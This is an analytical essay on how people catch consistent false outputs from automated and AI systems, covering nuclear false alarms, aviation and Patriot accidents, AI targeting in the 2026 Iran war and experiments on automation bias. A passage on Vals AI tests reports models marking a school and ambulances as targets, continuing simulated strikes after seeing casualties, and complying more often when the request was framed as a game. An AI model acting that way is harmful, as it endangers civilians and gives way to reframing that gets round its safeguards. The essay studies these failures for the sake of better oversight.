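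Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose argument the Archive summarises, asked what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and early data suggested that one of them might hit the United States. If the chip had failed that morning, the sensors would have confirmed that missiles were in the air, and officers would have had to decide whether there were four or 200.

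### Five launches over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes, it had reported five launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was real. No official Soviet inquiry is public, so most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave decades later.

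Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight from reaching its infrared sensor. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the sensor. The software counted a new launch each time the light caught another cloud.

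All five reported launches therefore had a common cause. The system rated the warning's reliability as "highest", and Petrov said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that a detected target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks. If these checks all used the same infrared picture, as seems likely, passing them was weak evidence that the missiles existed. Forden and colleagues say that the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit the next year, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections.

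Petrov gave several reasons for his doubts, and most depended on knowledge that was not on the screen:

- He expected a real attack to be much larger. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, writes that his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles.
- He knew the system well. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, reports that he had helped design and install the facility.
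- The warning seemed too clear. He was not sure that a target could pass every check under those conditions.
- Other specialists watching the American missile forces told him that they had seen nothing. His instructions treated them as a support service and required him to rely on the computer.
- Ground radar had not confirmed a launch, and he trusted it more than the satellites.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. According to Forden and colleagues, the radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left at most 15 minutes of warning. The satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. The radars would therefore have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. If Petrov decided within a few minutes, as his accounts suggest, the radars were independent of the satellites but could not yet have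 contradicted their warning. He became sure only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

The size of the reported attack was much better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American surprise attack on any night was 1 in 100,000 and that the new satellites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false alarm. An alarm would then be about 100 times as likely to be false as real. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds that the alarm was false rise to about 5,000 to 1, whereas Petrov put the chances at 50-50.

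Petrov's rule could still have failed in a different war. Soviet leaders feared a strike to destroy the political leadership and its communications, and such a strike might have begun with only a few missiles. Petrov based his judgment on what he knew planners expected, which did not prove what the Americans would do.

This knowledge fit the error only by luck. If the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for 200 missiles instead of five, the warning would have been just as false, but Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubting it. Petrov also thought it was lucky that he was on duty. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, would have passed on the alarm.

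Some popular details are wrong or uncertain. The BBC article first says that Petrov decided not to report the warning to his superiors, but later says that he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. The alert probably reached higher command centres automatically anyway. His memories of his motives also vary. Shuster quotes him saying that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war, but in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) he says that he had no time to think about that.

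Petrov caught a false output that was reported with high confidence and whose parts agreed, but there were probably other chances to catch it after him, which weakens the claim that he prevented a nuclear war. He was several levels down and could neither approve nor stop a launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, says in the same Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars before retaliating. Pavel Podvig, one of the three researchers who reconstructed the alarm, goes further in Korducki's article, saying that the leaders would not have launched without evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

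### Two frozen sensors outvote a third

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the aircraft before an airline returned it at the end of a lease. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2010.

The A320 has three sensors that measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the aircraft without following the procedure for protecting the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the flight, leaving both stuck at similar values.

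The flight computers compared the three readings and rejected the one that disagreed. It came from the third sensor, which was still working. The water had frozen the other two sensors in steady cruising flight, when both were measuring about the same angle, so their readings agreed.

The false readings were also plausible, since they were right for cruising flight, and nothing alerted the crew. At about 3,000 feet, the pilots slowed down to demonstrate the system that prevents a stall. That system relied on the angle-of-attack readings, which were no longer changing, so it could not intervene. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were wrong for the same reason.

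The crew had independent evidence in the cockpit, because their programme of checks listed the speeds at which the protection should act. If they had compared those speeds with the airspeed, they would have known to stop. The BEA concluded that they did not take the listed speeds into account. A stall warning still worked, but it sounded only about a minute before impact, and the crew lost control while trying to recover.

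The crash required both the frozen sensors and the pilots' improvised demonstration, although people often attribute it to the sensors. The BEA put the demonstration first in its conclusion and said that the blocked sensors made the protection unable to act. The frozen sensors had done no harm in cruising flight, and the demonstration was dangerous because the pilots relied on a protection that wasn't there.

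A crash the next year shows that conflicting readings can be deadly too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The aircraft's systems detected the disagreement at once and switched off the autopilot, but exposing the fault did not help the pilots understand what to do. They stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall amid a flurry of alerts.

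### Friendly aircraft classified as threats

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can classify each one as friendly, unknown or hostile. It bases the classification on the object's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Some accounts include a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

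The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's track fit the software's overly broad rules for such a missile, and the aircraft did not answer the identification query, probably because its transponder had failed. Since a missile would not have answered either, the two faults supported the same wrong classification, and the false output was consistent even though the faults had no common cause.

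The wider picture of air traffic over the region contained better evidence, but the battery's crew could not see it because their communications equipment had not yet arrived. They relied on a radio link through another battery and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

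Kahn and colleagues report that in some of these incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. They attribute this to automation bias, which they trace to the Army's preference for automatic operation, its training in rote drills and the system's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and a common account of these events is that an automatic weapon fired by itself.

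The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found fault with the Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. This makes bias a plausible part of the explanation, but the Tornado case alone doesn't prove it. The crew had little time, no reply from the aircraft and no view of the wider air traffic. Even a perfectly calibrated crew might have fired if it believed a missile was about to hit it.

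### The Vincennes and its correct data

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew believed an Iranian fighter was attacking them. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and showed their height, speed and radio codes.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports most of this. The ship's recorded data showed a steady climb and a radio code of the kind airliners use. But military aircraft can transmit that kind of code too, and the crew had to decide for themselves what the aircraft was. It is therefore more accurate to say that the crew misread correct data than that they overruled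 an identification by Aegis.

An operator on the USS Vincennes also briefly saw a code associated with Iranian fighters. The investigators thought it had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport that Flight 655 had just left, because the operator's equipment was still querying that area. After the operator reported the code, some of the crew apparently fitted later data to the idea of an attacking fighter, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

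Several people consulted other evidence in the seven minutes between take-off and the missile launch. One sailor looked for the flight in a list of airline schedules but missed it. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain of the Vincennes acknowledged the suggestion. The captain of the USS Sides, another American warship nearby, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, but the Vincennes did not receive that judgement in time.

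The Vincennes crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier. Both Petrov and the crew used knowledge from outside the machine, which helped only when their expectations were right. Petrov expected a real attack to be massive, and this helped him reject a false warning, but the crew expected an attack and misread true data as a result.

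### What accident records leave out

A single investigation can establish that a kind of failure is possible and show how it unfolds. The Perpignan crash proves that a certified airliner can reject a good sensor's reading because two bad sensors agree. But nobody can use these cases to estimate how often people catch false outputs, because most caught errors go unreported.

NORAD's figures suggest how much historians have left out. From January 1979 to June 1980, command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about signals that posed no threat to North America, or about seven a day. They held another 147 about possible threats. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and historians have mostly written about two of them.

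Those figures leave out many equipment faults. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had not kept records of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment before June 1980. NORAD spokesmen estimated that such messages occurred two or three times a year.

The faulty chip had already produced false warnings on 28 May 1980, six days before the first big alarm, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and another command post's screen showed 9,000. SAC's display cleared after about six seconds, and nobody convened a conference. Few people would have heard of the incident without the June alarms, and the National Security Archive made it public only in 2012.

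This selection can hide how much more often operators miss consistent errors than inconsistent ones. Suppose a system produces 1,000 inconsistent errors and 100 consistent ones. Operators catch 99 percent of the inconsistent errors and 90 percent of the consistent ones, and every error they miss causes an accident. The accident files will contain ten of each. A reader would conclude that the two kinds of error are equally dangerous, although operators are ten times as likely to miss a consistent error.

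Comparing good outcomes with bad ones doesn't solve the problem. The nuclear alarms are on record because they were frightening, and all of them ended safely. If one had not been recognized as false, there might have been nobody left to write the report. The other three cases are on record because people died. The officers at NORAD may have done better than the Patriot crews because they had direct access to several kinds of sensor, because they had more time, or only because the cases were recorded for opposite reasons.

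The people who write the records may also have an interest in how the events look. In his memo to Carter, Brown concluded that the 1979 alarm was reassuring and included points to stress to Congress and the press. NORAD's briefers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the attack was very probably false almost from the start, which is somewhat more flattering than Brown's statement that it was not immediately recognisable as false. Investigators have a different problem because they already know the answer, so a line in a flight schedule looks obvious to them when they know which flight to look for.

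The Defense Science Board came closest to supplying the missing context for the Patriot, noting that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the main phase of the war. Two shootdowns in millions of observations would mean a very low error rate per observation. But the Board did not know how many of those observations produced a false label that a crew caught, so nobody can say how good the crews were at catching false labels.

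## Reports from AI-assisted targeting in war

The warning systems in the accident records followed fixed rules, and investigators could examine them afterwards. Armies now use machine learning to find and rank targets. Most of what the public knows about its mistakes comes from journalists who quote unnamed officials. These accounts describe how operators missed, or nearly missed, particular errors, but not how often operators catch errors.

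### How a target moves through Maven

In the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon's targeting platform, Maven, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Van Roo, in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, divides targeting into six steps: identify things of interest, locate them, filter out unlawful targets, rank the rest, assign them to units, and fire. By 2024, Maven could do four of the six.

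The Pentagon has used machine vision in targeting since 2021, but language models arrived later. Accounts of the language models' role differ. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that they helped identify and rank targets in Iran, whereas Albergotti describes them as scanning and summarising documents for Maven.

Albergotti's sources said AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, such as a launcher on a road. A military base is usually a *deliberate target*, which analysts select in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures. US Central Command keeps these targets on a list built over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers check the targets again in the last day or two before a strike.

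A false item can gain support each time a system or person passes it on. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional man named Christo. Software translates a text message from a phone near a suspect building, and the translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst can't read the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Other software matches the phone to Christo and gives him a risk score of 7 out of 10, just high enough to classify him as an enemy fighter.

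The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, including machine-translated posts and Christo's Facebook contacts, about 30 percent of whom belong to the enemy force. The analyst confirms the score, and the commander receives a report in which all the evidence is consistent. But many civilians in a town where that force recruits would have such contacts, and the analyst examined Christo's contacts only because of the translation.

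Real translations can contain the same kind of error. The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that an Israeli system had mistaken "payment" for "payload", the kind of error that can put people on a target list.

If the translation, the phone match and the risk score are each independently right 90 percent of the time, and a mistake in any of them makes the conclusion wrong, the conclusion is right only 73 percent of the time. A commander who sees only the final score cannot see the uncertainty in the earlier steps. The analyst's confirmation can also look like a second opinion, even if the analyst read only the software's evidence.

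### A chatbot and a ship's cargo

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story from 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated during the Iran war that spring. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals from government databases and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the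 report more closely and discovered the mistake.

This was an error of interpretation, not of machine perception. Nobody has reported a sensor failure, and the manifest and intercepts may have been accurate. The case still shows how a claim can gain authority without new evidence.

Reformatting a claim does not change the odds that it is true. But readers had reason to treat the format as a sign of quality when an analyst had to write each report. Suppose analysts check 90 percent of claims before writing them up by hand. If software now produces half of all reports, which look the same as the analysts' reports, and nobody checks those, the chance that someone has checked a given report falls to 45 percent.

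*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the officials seem to have learned only during the late check that AI had helped produce the report, so until then they were trusting what looked like a colleague's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their data, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

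Keating also notes that CNN did not explain how officials found the error. They may have checked independent evidence about the cargo or become suspicious on learning that a chatbot was involved. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't judge how plausible the chatbot's answer would have seemed to a specialist.

Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that one of CNN's sources said such errors were not isolated but gave no number. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* adds that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the original intelligence has commented. All these articles retell CNN's story, so their agreement doesn't make it more certain.

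### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

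Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes evidence that contradicted the listing. Commercial satellite pictures showed that by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. Pictures from 2018 showed bright paint and a football field. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a system separate from the main database, and the listing stayed the same.

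Military Times reports that CNN's sources also blamed outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which they said Central Command had used to create the coordinates.

The New York Times found that targeting staff had used satellite pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school, but pictures of that age would date from around 2019, when the school's walls and football field were already there. The pictures may have been older than reported or less detailed, or someone may have looked at the school and not recognised it. If the pictures did show the school, its features gave reviewers a chance to question the listing, and the failure was partly in how the pictures were interpreted.

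Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to i24NEWS's *كيف قُصفت مدرسة في إيران*. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the strike.

The Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike, which began in March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes an attempt in July to make them public. In September, officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In November, the Pentagon still described the investigation as under way, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*.

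The outdated listing is the best-supported part of the story, because several news organisations reported it and satellite pictures show when the site changed. The account of what went wrong inside Central Command is less well supported, because it comes from unnamed officials and most articles that repeat it trace back to Bloomberg.

### Why an outdated file looks correct

The Minab listing resembles the earlier example of a record for a launcher site that closed years ago. Everything in such a file was once true, so its parts still agree with each other. Checking them against each other therefore can't distinguish the file from one on a current base, and only newer information can conflict with it.

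A file's age is therefore more informative than its consistency. If, for illustration, 1 percent of listed sites change their use each year, about 10 of 1,000 files will be wrong after one year and about 68 after seven. An operator who saw the date of each picture would know which files to check first, even though none looked wrong.

Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed an anomaly commonly asked for computer vision to check for changes between old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. If reviewers request the comparison only when something looks odd, they are least likely to request it for an internally consistent file, where it would help most.

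The 2019 note was the kind of independent evidence reviewers needed, but they were unlikely to see it if they worked only from the main database.

### The dispute over AI's part

Albergotti's sources blamed the human analysts who built the target list. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

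Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible, because software can make people less careful without producing a false output itself. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of outdated files when they think nobody else is checking, but only 20 percent when they think the software checks too. If the software doesn't check, the number of outdated files caught falls by two thirds. To bring the total back to 60 percent, the software would have to catch half of the files that the reviewers now miss.

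Time pressure is a competing explanation, because US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. At that pace, reviewers might have missed the school even if they had expected no help from Maven. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI programme, also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could already barely fill posts in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

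After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many. The function could have caught the Minab error if it had access to the 2019 note or a recent picture, but with only the main database it would have found no inconsistency.

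Nobody can calculate Maven's error rate from these reports. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days and described all of them as legitimate, while news organisations documented destroyed civilian buildings. Even a full list of wrongly struck targets would leave out the errors that reviewers caught before a strike, just as accident records mostly leave out errors that were caught in time.

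### Twenty seconds for each name

In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza suggested by an AI system called Lavender before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The 20-second figure is the one most often cited about human approval. Keating, who cites the same reporting, says that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" even though the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

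The Israeli military disputed this, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently. Officers could have skipped the required examination, so the denial doesn't settle what they did. But the testimony of a few unnamed officers can't establish what most of them did either. Nobody has published records of the review times or the data behind the 10 percent figure.

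Twenty seconds may be enough for a review if the reviewer is looking at relevant evidence. The radiologists in the Swedish mammogram study took about that long for each case, and their images contained evidence about the answer. If +972's account is right, the Israeli officers used the time to confirm that the target was male, which hardly bore on whether the target was a fighter. That check would catch a woman whom the system had wrongly listed but not a man whom it had mistaken for a fighter, even if the officers spent another minute on it.

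The "rubber stamp" account also contrasts with the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, in which Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve a strike when the intelligence came from AI. The experiments did not reproduce the pressure of the first weeks of a war, so both findings could be right.

### When the display shows one option

An operator may also have nothing to compare a wrong suggestion with. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an essay by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that targeting software can remove the alternatives before a person sees them. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the software shows a single "best" target, which the commander can only approve or reject. This differs from automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends.

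Suppose software gives the vehicle at the junction a 45 percent chance of being a launcher, 40 percent a truck and 15 percent a bus. If the screen shows only "launcher", the operator will probably look for features that fit a launcher. If it also shows "truck", the operator has a reason to look for features that distinguish the two. The second answer, like the flicker that a smoothing step hides, is a sign that the software's evidence was mixed.

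If this argument is right, teaching operators to be sceptical won't be enough, because doubting one suggestion doesn't reveal what the software left out. Talbert offers a training exercise as an illustration, not as proof. In the exercise, an AI system was following a person through a hotel's surveillance cameras. The person left by a side exit in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's footage below better matches elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk, but only after another sensor had suggested an exit.

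Talbert contrasts the triage trap with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which Talbert says crews could see contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. The British inquiry only partly supports this account, because the crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider air traffic.

Showing more options may not help if they all come from the same faulty source. If every hypothesis about the Minab site had come from the old database, the list might have included a barracks and a storage depot, but no school. None of the experiments on target identification compared a display with one answer to a display with several, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

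### Air Force trials of targeting aids

In a 2025 US Air Force exercise near Las Vegas called DASH-2, six industry teams and one military team built AI tools for choosing a weapon and an aircraft to attack an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human teams took about 16 minutes to produce three.

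Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The general gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. This was an error in planning, not perception, and it was detectable because the plan conflicted with the weather. But an operator who did not check the forecast, or did not know how cloud affects infrared sensors, would miss the conflict and might think the plan was complete.

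If an expert needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the time saved falls from almost 16 minutes to about six. The general blamed the short preparation time for some of the faults and expected a person to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. He didn't say how many plans were unworkable, and the article doesn't report how many of them the operators caught.

### Models shown the Minab site

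A test from November 2026 is relevant to Albergotti's claim that AI would probably not have made the Minab error. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI asked current AI models to mark military targets in satellite pictures of the area. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the pictures dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall between the school and the compound. A response counted as marking the school if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

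Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69 percent. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that this was double the rate of any other company's model, and that OpenAI's three models never marked it. Recent pictures therefore do not always prevent the error, at least when the model has no other information about the site.

The results reflect both what a model can recognise and which requests it will carry out. When Vals AI told the models that the task was part of a game, OpenAI's three models marked the school in 28, 41 and 34 percent of trials. Calling the task a game does not make a school harder to recognise, so their earlier perfect record probably came partly from caution about the request.

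The same distinction applies to the company's drone tests, which used mostly generated images based on the war in Ukraine. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. Some of these may have been perceptual mistakes, but in other cases a model may have recognised an ambulance and marked it anyway. In a separate task, models reported whether people were visible below a drone, and a simulated strike followed each positive report. Many models continued after seeing the casualties. Their reports could be accurate, so this task is better evidence about safeguards than about false outputs.

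Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real military work. Anthropic called the results unacceptable, but a spokesperson said the test measured image recognition, not Claude's part in any real operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The test had no human reviewer, so it can't show whether an operator would have rejected a box around the school.

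Unlike the figures for Lavender and Maven, the error rate of 22 in 32 has a known denominator, but all 32 attempts were at one place. It measures how consistently the model made this mistake, not how often it would be wrong across a list of targets. An operator who checked the answer by asking again would often get the same mistake. If each attempt independently has a 69 percent chance of marking the school, a majority of five attempts will mark it 82 percent of the time.

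## Trials of ways to help operators find errors

Asking the same model again is a poor way to check its answer, so researchers have looked for better methods. They have tested these on people who read X-rays, judge legal cases or run simulated machinery, but rarely on people who choose targets. None of the trials described here compared a false output that stays the same with one that keeps changing, so they only show whether a method helps people catch wrong outputs in general.

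Some remedies give operators independent evidence, while others only make them examine the information they already have more closely. Both kinds can also make operators reject more correct outputs.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One simple remedy is to hide the software's label until the operator has recorded a judgement of the picture. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60 percent likely. Eleven radiologists saw the triangles from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

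The triangles had more influence on the radiologists who saw them from the start. These radiologists reported the finding 48 percent of the time when the AI's rating was just above the threshold and 20 percent of the time when it was just below. The X-rays probably contained similar evidence in both cases, so the triangle seems to explain much of the difference. For radiologists who made a judgment before seeing the triangles, the figures were 40 and 25 percent.

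*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which 150 members of the public each read three criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. The AI's assessment matched the witness statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third.

| Share of correct answers | AI shown first | Person judges first |
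|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Dog X-rays, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Criminal case, AI wrong: the person's own judgement | 37% | 66% |
| Criminal case, AI wrong: answer given with the AI's assessment on screen | 34% | 43% |
| Criminal cases, AI right: own judgement correct in both cases | 63% | 35% |

The X-ray figures cover the findings on which experts were most likely to agree. Each finding is either present or absent, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has rejected its output. Radiologists who judged first rejected 66 percent of wrong outputs and 6 percent of right ones, which gives a sensitivity score *d′* of about 2.0. The others rejected 62 and 4 percent, for a score of about 2.1. These small differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that judging first made radiologists more sceptical of the AI in general without making them better at recognising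 its mistakes.

If these figures are right, judging first raises operators' accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right. It would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong about 6 percent of the time, so judging first would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output did at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The difference could easily be that large if the wrong output were a "launcher" label on a truck full of people.

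In the legal experiment, judging before seeing the AI's assessment helped people's first answers much more than their final ones. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's wrong assessment, but only 32 were right afterwards. Of the rest, 32 chose "medium" and only ten chose the AI's verdict. The difference in final answers between people who judged first and those who didn't could be due to chance.

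A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, confirmed that seeing a wrong assessment first distorts people's judgement. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, the average guilt rating was 18 out of 100 among people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment and 28 among those who had.

People differ greatly in how willing they are to revise a first answer. The veterinary radiologists changed only 5 percent of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who diagnosed first corrected between 35 and 47 percent of their wrong diagnoses after seeing AI advice, though they sometimes abandoned correct ones too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which covered 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants,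 more confident participants were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58), even after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. Operators who are confident in their first answer may therefore be more likely to reject both good and bad advice.

Another trial found little difference between showing radiologists an AI's output before their own reading and showing it afterward. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane and colleagues falsified 30 percent of the AI's outputs without telling the radiologists. The radiologists followed the false output in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct reading for it in 61 of 180 when they saw it second.

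Judging before seeing the software's answer may add little time. The veterinary radiologists took about as long per image in both groups, although their speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. A bigger problem is that some operators have nothing to judge for themselves. A drone operator can look at a vehicle and decide what it is before the label appears, so a software mistake can't influence that judgement, though camouflage could still fool both. A commander who receives only a finished target list can't do this, and an analyst whose software has picked ten clips from a hundred hours of video can't do it for anything the software left out.

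### Explanations that agree with the error

Developers often try to help users by having the software explain its output. A heatmap, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the label. But the explanation comes from the same model as the label. If it fits a wrong label, it makes the false output more consistent and probably more convincing.

An explanation can also expose a mistake. If the heatmap for a "launcher" label highlights the camouflage netting instead of the vehicle, the operator learns that the label has a weak basis. Suppose 10 of 100 "launcher" labels are wrong, and the heatmap falls on the vehicle for 81 of the 90 right labels but only 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Of the 15 labels whose heatmaps fall elsewhere, 6 are wrong, or 40 percent, which is a good reason to look again. An operator who rejected all 15 would catch 6 errors but lose 9 correct labels.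 If heatmaps looked equally good for right and wrong labels, they wouldn't help the operator find errors, but they might still make the operator more confident.

Results have been mostly disappointing. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, heatmaps helped 92 radiologists read mammograms only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Another experiment compared four types of explanation for chemotherapy prescriptions, and none made clinicians much better at spotting wrong recommendations.

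Both complex and very simple explanations can cause problems. In a study of personnel selection with 1,403 participants, complex explanations overloaded people. In a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested several formats for AI suggestions on tutors and online participants making tutoring decisions. People made more mistakes with wrong AI suggestions than without AI, whether the suggestions came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. When given only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66 percent of the time and online participants 76 percent.

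In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies of explainable AI that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not had all tested domain experts on realistic tasks. Many of the others used online workers, who had little reason to care whether, for example, a defendant would reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in those studies arose because participants lacked an incentive to check the AI's recommendations.

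The count is approximate, because the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown by type of participant adds up to ten. It also gives small and large studies the same weight. Incentives may well matter, but they can't be the whole explanation, since experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions on a task close to their daily work. Three studies in the survey also found some evidence of bias among experts on realistic tasks, though it was weaker.

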